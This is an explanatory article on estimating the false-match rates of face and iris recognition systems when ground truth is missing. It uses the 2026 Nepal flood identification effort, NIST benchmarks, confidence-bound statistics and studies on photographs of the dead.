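# Measuring the False-Match Rate of AI Identification Systems Where Nobody Knows the Right Answer

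## False matches and why the truth about them goes missing

An AI identification system identifies an unknown person by comparing an image, usually of a face, with images of people whose names are on file. Police use these systems to look for suspects, and armies and disaster teams use them to identify the dead. A false match occurs when the system pairs an image with the wrong person. Developers count false matches in tests where they already know who is in every picture. In the field, users do not know who the person is, and often nobody finds out afterwards. The false-match rate in the field, which matters most to the people concerned, is therefore the hardest to measure.

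The flood that struck Nepal on 26 August 2026 is a clear case. A glacier collapsed on the Chinese border and sent water, ice and rock down the Bhotekoshi and Trishuli rivers. By 9 September, according to Nepal's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Daily Situation Update on Bhote Koshi River Floods* (2026), searchers had recovered 1,367 bodies, and around 5,100 people were still missing. Police counted 498 of the bodies as partial remains. They had identified 102 bodies and handed them to families. They were relying on DNA to identify the rest, and the country has two laboratories that can do this work. Peoples' Review's *Bhotekoshi disaster* (2026) put the load in early October at 3,685 samples. One of the laboratories normally analyses 1,000 to 1,500 a year.

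### Ninety matches

Two Indian developers tried to fill this gap with FaceTagr, a face comparison system they had built. They set up a portal for Nepal with Samir Panthi, a former college friend who runs the Houston company Nowtrkit. Baral describes how it works in *An algorithm is trying to put names to Nepal’s flood dead*. A family enters the missing person's name, age, sex, last known location and distinguishing features, and uploads a clear photograph. The software compares it with pictures of unidentified bodies, which the team collects from police and other public sources, and narrows thousands of records to five or ten likely candidates. The family looks through them, and the team passes possible matches to the police for official verification.

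About 500 missing people were on the system when Panthi told Baral that "we have been able to identify about 90 bodies" and that the families had already received the remains. SBS News' *Only 7% of Bodies Identified in Nepal's Great Flood* (2026), machine-translated from Korean, reports a weaker claim from the company, that it had "potentially confirmed" the identities of 90 of the 500.

These are very different claims, and the stronger one is hard to reconcile with the police count. It would make FaceTagr responsible for 90 of the 102 bodies that police had returned by then. Pokharel and Chaudhary (2026) reported in *20 identified out of 669 flood victims as Nepal prepares mass burials* that relatives had identified 20 bodies by the evening of 29 August, three days after the flood. If the 102 include those 20, FaceTagr must have helped identify at least eight of them, which is possible only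 if the portal was running and families were using it within those three days.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. About 5,200 people were missing or newly identified, and searchers had found 869 whole bodies, about one for every six people. If the 500 people on FaceTagr were typical, about 84 of them had a whole body in a morgue. Ninety correct identifications would mean that the system had found practically all of them, including people whose faces were so damaged that police thought photographs useless. The 500 may not have been typical, since a family that has already spotted a likely photograph has more reason to register. Even so, the 90 were more likely promising candidates, only some of whom the police later confirmed.

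Nobody outside the project can say how many fall into each group. The public accounts do not give the number of searches, the number of families who rejected all ten candidates, or the number of the 90 that anyone checked by a method other than looking.

DNA results have not settled the matter. The New Indian Express' *Nepal makes first DNA matches of August flood victims* (2026) reported that the first 13 identifications came in early December, about 100 days after the flood. All 13 were Nepalis, though hundreds of foreigners were among the dead and missing. ABC News' *Nepal returns remains of 10 flood victims to families after DNA matches* (2026) reported that by the time families collected the first ten of these bodies, authorities had returned 112 others on physical identification alone. Neither article mentions FaceTagr. The 13 results also could not have tested Panthi's claim as Baral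 reported it, because they concerned bodies that the authorities still held, and Panthi's 90 had supposedly been returned already.

### What there is to measure

Panthi also told Baral that the system matches living people with up to 99 percent accuracy, and does worse on the dead because of swelling, injuries and closed eyes. The 99 percent figure could mean several things, and under some of those meanings the system would perform disastrously in a morgue.

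In any search, the *probe* is the image to be identified and the *gallery* is the set of known people the software compares it with. When morgue staff start from a photograph of a body, the body is the probe and the registered missing people are the gallery. A family that uploads a photograph searches in the opposite direction, but the pairs of faces are the same. For each pair, the software computes a *score*, its measure of how alike the two images are. The operator sets a *threshold*, and the software reports pairs that score above it as matches.

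A *mated pair* shows the same person twice, and a *non-mated pair* shows two different people. Each kind has its own error:

- The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that the system reports as matches.
- The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that it fails to match.

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so neither number means much without the other. "99 percent accuracy" could mean an FNMR of 1%, where the system misses one mated pair in a hundred, or a far worse FMR of 1%, where it wrongly matches one non-mated pair in a hundred.

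A morgue search makes a great many comparisons at once, so the staff need to know the *false positive identification rate* (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return a match. A family that has been given a match instead wants to know the chance that it is wrong. Over many matches, this is the *false share of hits*, the proportion of reported matches that are wrong.

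Some searches have no threshold. NIST (2019), a report from the US standards agency that tests face recognition algorithms, uses "investigation" for a threshold of zero and "identification" for anything higher. At zero, the software returns its best candidates however poor they are, so every search for a person outside the gallery returns somebody and the FPIR is always 100%. A search that returns a list of five or ten faces looks much like this, though it is unclear from Baral's account whether FaceTagr also applies a cut-off. If it does not, the relative who points at one of the ten faces makes the identification, and any useful error rate has to include that choice.

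### From one comparison to a gallery

For systems that do use a threshold, a short calculation leads from the FMR to the FPIR. Take a body whose owner is not in the gallery, so that every comparison is non-mated. The chance that one comparison stays below the threshold is 1 − FMR. If the gallery holds *N* people and the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them stay below is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself *N* times. A false positive happens whenever at least one does not:

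FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When *N* × FMR is much smaller than 1, the FPIR is almost exactly *N* × FMR, so doubling the gallery doubles the rate of false positives even though the software has not changed. With an FMR of 1% and 500 people in the gallery, the FPIR is 99.3%, which means the system would match nearly every stranger in the morgue to somebody in the gallery.

Suppose a morgue holds 1,300 bodies and the gallery has entries for 500 missing people, roughly the scale of the Nepal operation. In this example, the other numbers are invented: 100 of the bodies belong to people in the gallery, and the system finds 80 of them. The other 1,200 bodies have no entry, so any match for them is false.

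At an FMR of one in a million, the FPIR is 0.05%, so 1,200 searches produce 0.6 false hits on average. Staff would see about 80 hits, almost all correct. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the FPIR is close to 5%, and the same searches produce about 60 false hits alongside the 80 true ones, so about three in seven hits are wrong.

| FMR | FPIR, 500 in gallery | False hits | True hits | False share of hits |
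|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.6 | 80 | under 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 6 | 80 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 5% | about 60 | 80 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 472 | 80 | 86% |

The table leaves out about five more false matches. The 100 bodies that do have an entry can also match a stranger's photograph, at a rate of one in 10,000.

The rows could all describe one product with one threshold, used on different pictures, rather than a mix of good and bad products. An FMR depends on both the software and the images, so a threshold that gives one in a million on passport photographs may give a different rate on faces that have spent a week in a river. The staff cannot tell which row applies to them. If there are 140 hits, 80 might be right and 60 wrong, or all 140 might be right because more of the dead were in the gallery than anyone supposed. The number of hits does not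 distinguish these cases, because nobody knows how many bodies have an entry.

That unknown number does as much to the false share as the FMR does. Write *U* for the bodies without an entry, *M* for the bodies with one, and *h* for the fraction of those that the system finds. Then

false share of hits = (U × FPIR) / (U × FPIR + M × h)

In the invented morgue, at an FMR of one in 10,000, the share of hits that are wrong is 60 / (60 + 80), or about 43%. Now suppose that only ten of the 1,300 bodies had an entry, perhaps because few families had heard of the portal. The system finds eight of them, and the false hits rise slightly to about 63. Almost nine in ten hits are then wrong, although the software, threshold and FMR have not changed. A vendor who knew the FMR exactly still could not tell a family how far to trust a match.

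### Where the formula breaks

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* describes two limits of the formula. One is that it doesn't fit every search method. Most algorithms compute *N* separate scores, sort them and return those above the threshold. A significant minority work differently, and some of these adjust the highest non-mated scores so that the FPIR stays constant however large the gallery grows. The formula gives the wrong answer for such a system, and the only way to learn its FPIR is to run searches and count the false positives.

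The other limit is that a system seldom has a single FMR. Two young men from the same district are more likely to trigger a false match than a young man and an old woman. NIST therefore uses a table of rates, one for each pair of demographic groups. The FPIR for a probe from group *i* is then approximately the sum of FMR_ij × n_j over all groups *j*, where *n_j* is the number of people from group *j* in the gallery.

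Suppose that 400 of the 500 missing people on the morgue's list are local men and 100 are foreign women, and that false matches happen only within a group, at a rate of one in 10,000. A search on a dead local man then has 400 chances of a false match and an FPIR of about 4%, while a search on a dead foreign woman has 100 chances and an FPIR of about 1%. An FMR averaged over pairs of people from all over the world would be too low for both, because most of those pairs would mix the groups and so never match. NIST notes that in real systems false matches between groups are far from negligible, and that some algorithms quite often confuse young males and young females. Fingerprints and irises are easier in this respect, because researchers widely regard their false match rates as much the same across groups.

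The calculation also assumes that every probe is equally prone to false matches. Suppose a tenth of the bodies, the most swollen ones, have an FMR of one in 1,000 and the rest have none. The average is still one in 10,000, and the expected number of false matches is still 60. But they now fall on about 47 bodies instead of 58, and several of those 47 match two or three missing people at once. This might help the staff, since a body with three names attached is an obvious problem. But it would make any estimate of the FMR calculated from the number of bodies with a hit inaccurate.

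### How the truth goes missing

Everything so far depends on having an FMR, and measuring one requires *ground truth*, the correct answer about who is in an image, established independently of the system. The procedure that supplies ground truth is the *reference method*, which in Nepal is DNA comparison. Without ground truth, false matches can't be counted. Even with it, a test of limited size gives only an upper bound on the rate of a rare error. The Nepal case shows four ways ground truth can be lost, which do different kinds of damage.

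If a family wrongly recognises a body and takes it home without anyone checking the identification, the mistake may never be discovered. Another family goes on searching for a body that is no longer in any morgue, and their failure to find it looks the same as that of thousands of families whose relatives were never recovered from the river. Authorities in Nepal returned 112 bodies on physical identification, and some of those may well have been misidentified. Police were also collecting DNA, but they had 1,280 samples from bodies, close to the 1,265 bodies and parts that were still unidentified, which suggests that few of the returned bodies had been sampled.

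More often, somebody checks only some of the matches, and chooses which ones for reasons connected with the errors. Practice in Nepal varied. At one identification centre, police would not release any body before the DNA report arrived, according to the news site Onlinekhabar. In Pokhara, the hospital was releasing bodies as families identified them, and police had taken DNA samples from five families whose claims were in doubt.

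*Two families claim the same body* (Pariyar, 2026) describes one of those claims, which concerned Body No 1003. The family of Gopal Dahit, a hydropower worker, had identified him from a photograph. The hospital was ready to hand over the body on a Saturday evening, but the family waited for his elder brother, who was still travelling. By the time the brother arrived on Sunday, relatives of Damodar Basyal, a tourist guide, had claimed the same body, and the authorities ordered a DNA test. If the brother had arrived sooner, the hospital would probably have released the body without a test, and there would have been no sign that one was needed.

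Checking matches only when someone disputes them gives a distorted rate. In the invented morgue, 60 of the 140 hits are wrong. If a rival family comes forward for 30 of the wrong hits and five of the right ones, and police test those 35 bodies, they will find 86% of the matches false, twice the real share. Had they tested the 50 best-preserved bodies instead, because DNA is easier to extract from them, they might have found five errors and reported a rate of 10%. This is *verification bias*, the error that arises when the checked matches differ from the unchecked ones. It can make the rate too high or too low, depending on why people check. If police check only hits, they also learn nothing about the 20 people in the gallery whose bodies the system missed.

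Some checks are not independent of the match they are meant to test. Basyal's brother pointed to a mole and thick lips. Dahit's sister said that the teeth, forehead, lips, hands, chest and face all matched. Both families believed they had found their relative, and at least one was wrong. Pariyar mentions no software in the case, and both families had started from photographs. Face recognition makes this problem worse because it searches the whole collection and shows the family only the faces most like the missing man's. Any stranger on that list is there because he looks like their relative, so if the family confirms a match, their judgement rests on much the same resemblance as the system's score.

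If families in the hypothetical morgue accepted all 80 true hits and half of the 60 false ones, the morgue would record 110 confirmed identifications and no errors, though 30 of the 110 (27%) would be wrong. The 90 identifications in Nepal may or may not include such errors, and the families' acceptance of the remains is not enough to tell.

Finally, the right answer may come months later. Nepal's police planned for this by burying bodies under numbers with recorded locations, so that they could exhume them after a DNA match. Pariyar reports that the rules protect burial sites from construction for 12 years. The identities of the buried dead can therefore still be recovered later, which is much better than most field users of these systems can hope for. The early results are a poor sample, though, because the first bodies identified are the easy ones, and they may also be easy for a face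 recognition system. Blood gives a DNA profile fairly easily, while bones and teeth can take days, and no profile is useful until a relative has given a sample to compare it with.

A late answer also can't be used to measure the system unless somebody has kept the list of candidates it produced, their scores and the family's choice. Sushil Singh, who coordinates the technical side of the FaceTagr project in Nepal, told Baral that the team permanently deletes the information from the system once officials confirm an identification. That is a reasonable promise to make to grieving families about their photographs. Panthi did say that the team would give the government its identification reports and supporting documents. Unless those include the candidate lists and scores, the deletion removes the evidence about a match just when somebody could first have checked it.

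## Benchmark tests with known identities

A benchmark avoids the problem of missing ground truth by using photographs of people whose identities are already on file. Testers run the software on these photographs and count its errors. The main benchmark for face recognition is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images that it does not share with them.

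The images come from US government work. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's restatement of NIST's results, describes four main collections: posed photographs of visa applicants, police mugshots, webcam pictures from border crossings, and pictures from unattended kiosks. Some of the identity labels supplied with the images are wrong. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, one of the NIST scientists behind the tests, lists people who are on file under two identities as a cause of high scores between supposed strangers. The test counts a correct high score for such a pair as a false match, which makes the measured FMR too high.

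### Choosing the error rate in advance

A raw score means little, because each developer uses its own scale. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2024 gave 6,803.72 and one from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of photographs of different people would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gave 2,521, a score that 48% of such pairs would reach.

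NIST chooses a target FMR and sets the threshold to produce it. The software compares a large number of non-mated pairs, NIST ranks the scores, and the threshold is the score that only the chosen share of pairs reaches. With ten million pairs and a target of one in a million, it is the tenth-highest score. NIST then counts the mated pairs that score below the threshold to calculate the FNMR. The results tables therefore show the FNMR measured at an FMR that NIST chose in advance.

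Neurotechnology gives these figures for 19 October 2026, when NIST listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers:

| Images compared | FMR set at | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot and mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
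| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

On mugshots, the median algorithm does almost as well as the best one. On border photographs, it misses about 17 times as many matches as the best one. On kiosk photographs, even the best algorithm misses one matching pair in 30, although the people photographed were alive and cooperating.

This table shows the effect of poor images only as missed matches, because NIST adjusts the threshold to hold the FMR at its target in every row. A police force or a morgue keeps the threshold fixed. Grother's slides show that the FMR at a fixed threshold rises as heads turn away from the camera, and that very small, coarse images of two different people can get a high score.

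For one-to-many search, the main collection that NIST described in 2019 had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm achieved top performance in the latest round. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* gives a best error rate of 0.07% for an earlier round, in searches of 12 million mugshots. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, which covers older results, gives both error rates for the best algorithm, which missed 0.12% of people at an FPIR of 0.3%.

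An FPIR of 0.3% across 12 million people is strict, corresponding to an FMR of one in four billion by the formula in the previous section. NIST can check the FPIR without billions of independent pairs by searching for people who are not in the gallery and counting the searches that return somebody, which at this rate is about three in every thousand.

Benchmark tests cover searches without a threshold less well. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first on the list, but with a score too weak to distinguish from the score of a false match. A human reviewer then has to decide by looking at the images.

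### Strangers who look alike

The FMR in the one-to-one tests above is an average over pairs of the same sex but mixed ages and nationalities. NIST also measures the harder case, in which the two people are alike. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* fixed each algorithm's threshold at an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000, and then counted false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using only high-quality frontal portraits. Grother mapped the results by country for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. Pairs of Polish men matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, pairs of Indian men once in 3,700, and pairs of Ghanaian men once in 1,550. A Polish man and a Ghanaian man matched at most once in a million comparisons, the lowest value on the map.

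In the hypothetical morgue with 500 missing people in its gallery, the FPIR would be 1.5% at the nominal FMR. It would be nearly 13% if the dead and the missing were all young Indian men, the group geographically nearest to Nepalis. Better photographs would not remove this difference. According to NIST, false matches come mainly from real likeness between faces and occur even in pristine images, and an algorithm can confuse members of a group more often if its training data contained too few of them.

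In a search, differences in FPIR between groups also reflect the make-up of the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes an algorithm whose FPIR was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 East European and 10,675 West African women. If the false matches fell within each group, the FMR was roughly 60 times the East European rate for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women, so the tenfold gap between those two groups' FPIRs comes mostly from the make-up of the gallery. For this reason, NIST warns that its FPIR table does not carry over to other galleries.

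NIST's groups are still broad. NIST has no detailed data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth, choosing countries with little recent migration from other continents. It puts Nepal in a South Asian group with India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Afghanistan and Myanmar. People from one Himalayan valley probably resemble each other more than two random members of that group do. Some of the missing will also be brothers or sisters, and Grother lists siblings and twins as a cause of high scores between different people.

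### Putting a bound on a rare error

Suppose a tester compares *n* non-mated pairs and finds no false matches. The true FMR need not be zero. If it is *p* and the comparisons are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest error rate still compatible with the result at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. To find it, set the chance equal to 5%:

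(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, so *p* is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. A test of 300 pairs without an error supports the claim that the FMR is at most 1%. Supporting a claim of at most one in a million takes three million pairs without an error.

A tester can get millions of pairs from a few thousand people by comparing everyone with everyone else, but those pairs are not independent. With photographs of 2,000 people, there are 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs, and 3/*n* is 1.5 in a million, but each person appears in 1,999 of the pairs.

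Suppose one person in 1,000 has a face that the software confuses with 1% of all other faces, and no other pairs produce false matches. The true FMR is then about 20 in a million. A sample of 2,000 people has a 13.5% chance of containing none of these confusable faces. If it contains none, the tester finds no errors in nearly two million pairs and reports a 95% upper bound of 1.5 in a million, about one-thirteenth of the true rate. A 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, but here it is too low at least 13.5% of the time.

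Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, worked out how much the overlap between pairs matters. For *G* people, the variance of the measured FMR is

Var = [2 / (G(G − 1))] × V + [4(G − 2) / (G(G − 1))] × C

Here *V* is the variance of the result for a single pair of people, and *C* is the covariance between two pairs that share a person, which reflects how much a false match in one pair raises the chance of a false match in the other. If *C* were zero, only the first term would remain, and the variance would be the same as for independent pairs. With 2,000 people, the multiplier on *C* is almost 4,000 times the multiplier on *V*, so a covariance of about one four-thousandth of *V* doubles the variance of the estimated rate.

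Fogliato and colleagues compared methods of calculating an interval around a measured error rate. In one simulation, with 50 people and five images of each, two algorithms had the same accuracy, but three of the six methods made one look worse than the other. The bootstrap, a popular method, redraws samples from the test data many times to see how much the result varies. It is unreliable when errors are very rare, because redrawing from a test with no false matches always gives an error rate of zero. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that still works when the error rate is near zero, with its variance adjusted for pairs that share people. They recommend two versions of the bootstrap only where errors are more common.

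In the worst case, comparisons among 2,000 people are equivalent to only 1,000 independent comparisons, as many as there would be if each person appeared in one pair. The bound would then be 0.3%. The equivalent number is usually somewhere between 1,000 and 1,999,000. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured it for IJB-C, a public benchmark of 3,531 people whose official test has 15.6 million non-mated comparisons. They resampled the people 1,000 times and found that, at an FMR of one in a million, these comparisons were equivalent to about 2.7 million independent ones. The software made 15 false matches at that threshold, equivalent to fewer than three independent errors. A common rule in biometrics requires 30, and a looser one requires ten, so IJB-C is too small for the one-in-a-million results that researchers publish on it.

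NIST has far more people to work with, and in one analysis it made 195 billion comparisons among 696,288 people. The problem is much worse for anyone who tests a system on the spot. A disaster team with photographs of 200 reliably identified people has 19,900 pairs. Even if all the pairs were independent and none produced a false match, the upper bound on the false-match rate would be one in 6,600, which allows an FPIR of 7% in a gallery of 500.

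### When the test faces were in the training data

Developers train face recognition software on millions of labelled photographs, so it learns to tell those particular people apart. If the same people appear in a test, the software has an advantage it will not have with strangers. Public benchmarks are vulnerable to this overlap because their makers, like the makers of training sets, often collected photographs of celebrities from the web.

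Dai and colleagues measured the effect in November 2026. They used existing models, unchanged, that had been trained on WebFace42M, a web collection of about two million people. They tested the models on a second web collection, MS1MV3, with 93,431 people. To find out who was in both, they searched WebFace42M for each test person, using a separate matcher trained on other data. They set the matcher's threshold by searching for 4,000 people from WebFace42M with their own entries hidden, and chose the score that only 0.1% of them exceeded. The search flagged 88.6% of the people in the test.

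They then dropped the flagged people, merged duplicate entries among the rest, and measured the same model again on the 10,102 people who were left:

| FMR set at | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, flagged people removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

Twenty random subsets of the same size gave between 1.24% and 1.87% at the strictest setting, so the smaller number of people does not explain the increase. Much of the increase comes from a higher threshold. With everyone included, one non-mated pair in a million scored above 0.339. Without the flagged people, that threshold rose to 0.527 because the model had not learned to separate the lookalikes among the remaining people.

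Dai and colleagues present this as a problem of missed matches, but it also causes false matches. An operator who set the threshold at 0.339, expecting one false match in a million, would get a higher rate on new faces. Judging by the other thresholds they report, the real FMR would be between one in a million and one in 10,000.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The random subsets rule out the number of people as the cause, but the 10,102 people may also differ from the rest in other ways. For example, people with blurred photographs are harder to find in the training collection, so they are more likely to stay in the test, and they are also harder to recognise. The choice of photographs can matter even more than the overlap. In a further experiment on 150,000 people who were not in the model's training data, the FNMR at a false-match rate of one in a million was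 18.5% with four random photographs of each person and 0.85% with the first four on file. All the overlap measurements cover one training collection, and its official download site no longer exists, so the audit is hard to repeat.

The audit also had to check matches without knowing the right answers, the problem it was meant to solve. When the matcher searched for the people in IJB-C, it flagged 510 of 3,567. One annotator looked at 100 of those flags, could not judge 42 because the training image showed no usable face, and confirmed 40 of the other 58. After weighting, 69% of the flags were correct and roughly 150 were wrong. A false-positive rate of 0.1% should have produced about four wrong flags. Blank and blurred training images, which matched many people at once, explain some of the excess. The annotator may also have rejected some true matches. Another likely reason is *distribution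 shift*, a difference between the images a system was tested on and those it is used on, since the threshold came from one collection and the searches from another.

NIST's images are not public, so developers are much less likely to have trained on them. Accuracy figures that developers calculate themselves on public photographs deserve more suspicion.

### A simulated departure gate

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) tested a situation closer to real use, in which passengers board an aircraft by face instead of boarding pass. They used photographs of people entering the United States to build galleries for 567 simulated flights of 420 passengers each. They then searched every gallery with 127,258 photographs of 123,075 people leaving the country. At most 420 of these people belonged on any one flight, and the rest served as strangers trying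 to board it.

Each gallery held people from a single region of the world, because a real flight to Japan carries many Japanese passengers and a gallery of similar people produces more false matches. The researchers ranked the top scores from about 72 million non-mated searches and used the 21,575th highest as the threshold. This gives an FPIR of 0.0003, which lets one stranger in 3,333 aboard. At that threshold, with one photograph of each passenger in the gallery, the best algorithm missed 0.13% of passengers and missed no one on 428 of the 567 flights. A leading algorithm from 2018 missed 1.29%. With 42,000 people in the gallery, as at an airport checkpoint, the lowest miss rate was 0.43%.

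In this test, the researchers chose the false positive rate beforehand and set the threshold using the same photographs they used to measure accuracy. An airport, by contrast, starts with the vendor's recommended threshold and adjusts it. Grother and colleagues call this process imprecise because the false positive rate changes with the people and the image quality. They had no record of which camera took each picture, or where and when, so they could not replay real flights. They were also unsure how well their pictures represented those that airports use. A plan to test the operational algorithm on its own images fell through, partly because of the pandemic.

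On visits to airports in June 2019, Grother did see some of the working system's errors in person, when cameras at the gate accidentally captured airline staff and matched them to passengers. The researchers also suggest finding passengers matched to each other by counting people who seem to board the same plane twice, since one of the two boardings must be a mistake. A morgue could similarly check for two bodies matched to the same missing man, since at least one of those matches must be wrong.

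### What a result covers

Grother writes in his slides that a face recognition search will always succeed if the algorithm is a recent leading one and the person is in the gallery, in a photograph that is not too old. The image must also be unmanipulated, and its quality must stay within what he calls the "capture envelope", which allows the head to be turned only a few degrees. In a morgue, the staff do not know whether the person is in the gallery, and the face may be far outside the envelope.

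Benchmarks are most useful for comparing developers, because every algorithm is tested on the same images. Poor results are also good evidence that an algorithm will do badly elsewhere, since one that confuses strangers in clear portraits is unlikely to do better on damaged faces. Good results are weaker evidence of how an algorithm will perform, because they apply only to the tested version, at the tested threshold, on similar people and pictures. Grother and colleagues tested prototypes from developers' laboratories, and a threshold often stops being valid when the developer releases a new version. An agency that keeps using an old version, as Grother warns some may, cannot rely on the developer's latest ranking.

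Submission to NIST is also voluntary. If a developer has never submitted its software, there is no independent table for converting its scores into an FMR. Other companies' results are a poor substitute, because the median and best results differ by a factor of 17 on the same photographs. The buyer can test the software on its own labelled photographs, which are likely to be few, or accept the developer's figure, such as the 99 percent that Panthi quoted for FaceTagr.

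## Controlled tests on degraded images and on the dead

NIST's benchmarks use photographs of living people, most of whom cooperated with the photographer. To measure errors in worse conditions, researchers have tested systems on images degraded in known ways and on photographs of dead people who had already been identified. Most of the tests on the dead are small, and they provide better evidence about missed matches than about false ones.

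### Faces from a mortuary

*Facial recognition for disaster victim identification* (Michalski, Malec and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest test of face recognition on the dead. The researchers used a commercial algorithm from Cognitec to search mortuary photographs from the Victorian Institute of Forensic Medicine in Australia against portraits of more than 3.3 million people. This gallery stood in for the passport and driving licence photographs that a government might hold. Each of the 7,960 mortuary images in the matching test showed someone with at least one portrait in the gallery. The researchers searched every image twice, once with that person's portraits in the gallery and once without them, so any match in the second search was false.

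Most mortuary photographs were never compared. The software first has to turn a face into a template, a set of numbers that describes it, and this failed for 76% of the images that showed a face. For front-on portraits the failure rate was 11%, with 10% for drowned people and 39% for burned people.

For the portraits that yielded a template, Michalski and colleagues give results at a threshold where 40% of searches for people not in the database still returned a candidate. At that threshold, the right person was among the first 100 candidates in 53% of searches and came first in 46%. Counting the portraits that yielded no template, the software would have listed the right person for about 47% of the dead.

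The FPIR was as high as 40% because the gallery was enormous. By the formula that links the two rates, it corresponds to an FMR of about one in 6.5 million. With the same FMR and 500 people in the gallery, only one search in 13,000 for an absent person would return anybody. A disaster team could therefore use a much lower threshold and would find more of the dead. It is hard to say how many more, because the team's gallery would probably consist of families' own snapshots, which Michalski and colleagues did not test.

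Michalski and colleagues also compared causes of death. Faces damaged by burning or other injuries scored lower against their own portraits, but their scores against strangers hardly changed. The researchers conclude that harder cases carry no greater risk of misidentification. The test had only 68 portraits of drowned people and 12 of burned people, so it is weak evidence about victims of floods and fires. With 68 searches, a measured FPIR of 40% has a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 52%, so the test could miss a sizeable difference between drowning and other deaths. Even if no search had returned a false match, the true FPIR could be as high as 4% for drowned faces and 22% for burned ones.

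Matches can also become less trustworthy while the FPIR stays constant. If damage to the faces in the hypothetical morgue cuts the true hits from 80 to 30 and the false hits stay at 60, the false share of hits rises from 43% to 67%. A family offered a match for a badly damaged body therefore has more reason to doubt it.

The category "drowning" records how people died, and the results are not broken down by how long a body had been in the water. Michalski and colleagues cite an earlier test on 330 images of people who drowned crossing the Mediterranean, in which the best algorithm had an *equal error rate* (the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and the FNMR are the same) of 13.2%. An FMR of 13.2% would falsely match each body to about 66 of 500 missing people. Cornett, Bolme and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of postmortem decomposition on face recognition*, studied faces as bodies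 decomposed, but they had no photographs of those people alive.

### Comparison by eye

Where software returns a list of candidates, a person has to compare the faces. Wilkinson, Pizzolato and colleagues (2024) tested a written procedure for doing this in *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification*. A researcher who had never compared faces before tried to match 29 dead people, all already identified, with 29 sets of photographs taken in life. The 29 came from Italian forensic casework that included migrants.

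A quick review of sex, age, skin tone and distinguishing marks ruled out most of the combinations, including one correct pair. Of the 71 pairs that remained, the researcher kept 27 of the 28 correct ones and 9 of the 43 wrong ones as possible matches. That is a false positive rate of 1.1% over all 812 non-mated pairs, which is the figure to compare with a machine's FMR. Wilkinson and colleagues report 21% because they count only the 43 wrong pairs left after the quick review. At 1.1%, a search of 500 missing people would leave five or six wrong candidates for each body, and probably more in a disaster where most of the dead come from one district, because the quick review would rule out fewer people.

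If the researcher had always named the best-supported candidate, three of the 29 bodies would have received the wrong name. In a correction published three weeks later, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy of this rule at 91.7%, with 6.9% false positives and 10.3% false negatives. The 6.9% is three errors among 43 comparisons. A family would care more about the three errors among 29 bodies, which is 10.3%, with a wide 95% interval of about 2% to 27% because there were so few bodies. Every body also had matching photographs in the set, so the test had no case where the correct answer was that none of the candidates matched.

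Three practitioners then judged 15 of the pairs, eight of them non-mated. All three kept every correct match. The one with 30 years' experience also kept one wrong pair, the newly trained one kept two, and the one with about two years' experience kept five. The combined false positive rate in the paper is 17.8%, or eight errors in 45 judgements. But 21 of those judgements were of mated pairs, where a false match was impossible. The rate for the other 24 is 33%.

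Errors were associated with having few or poor-quality photographs of the person alive. Two-thirds of these photographs were of moderate or insufficient quality, and a quarter had filters, retouching or other alterations. The condition of the body made no apparent difference, but three-quarters of the bodies were fresh and none was past the early stages of decay.

### Irises and sinuses

Iris recognition has a much larger set of comparisons. Bhuyian, Farmanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mortality*, collected eye images from 259 bodies at a medical examiner's office in New York State and added earlier collections from Warsaw, for a total of 338 people. They ran five matching programs on 122,448 mated and 32.3 million non-mated pairs of infrared images. The best program had an equal error rate of 10% for men and 12% for women, and the worst had 36% for both. Most of the loss in accuracy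 came in the first 72 hours after death.

The 32.3 million comparisons are far from independent, because they come from at most 36,500 different pairs of people, each compared almost 900 times on average. They also match images taken after death with each other, whereas a morgue would search a gallery of irises recorded in life. Only one person in the study had images from both before and after death. For that person, the best program had an equal error rate of 1%, which suggests that such matching can work but doesn't establish an error rate for anyone else.

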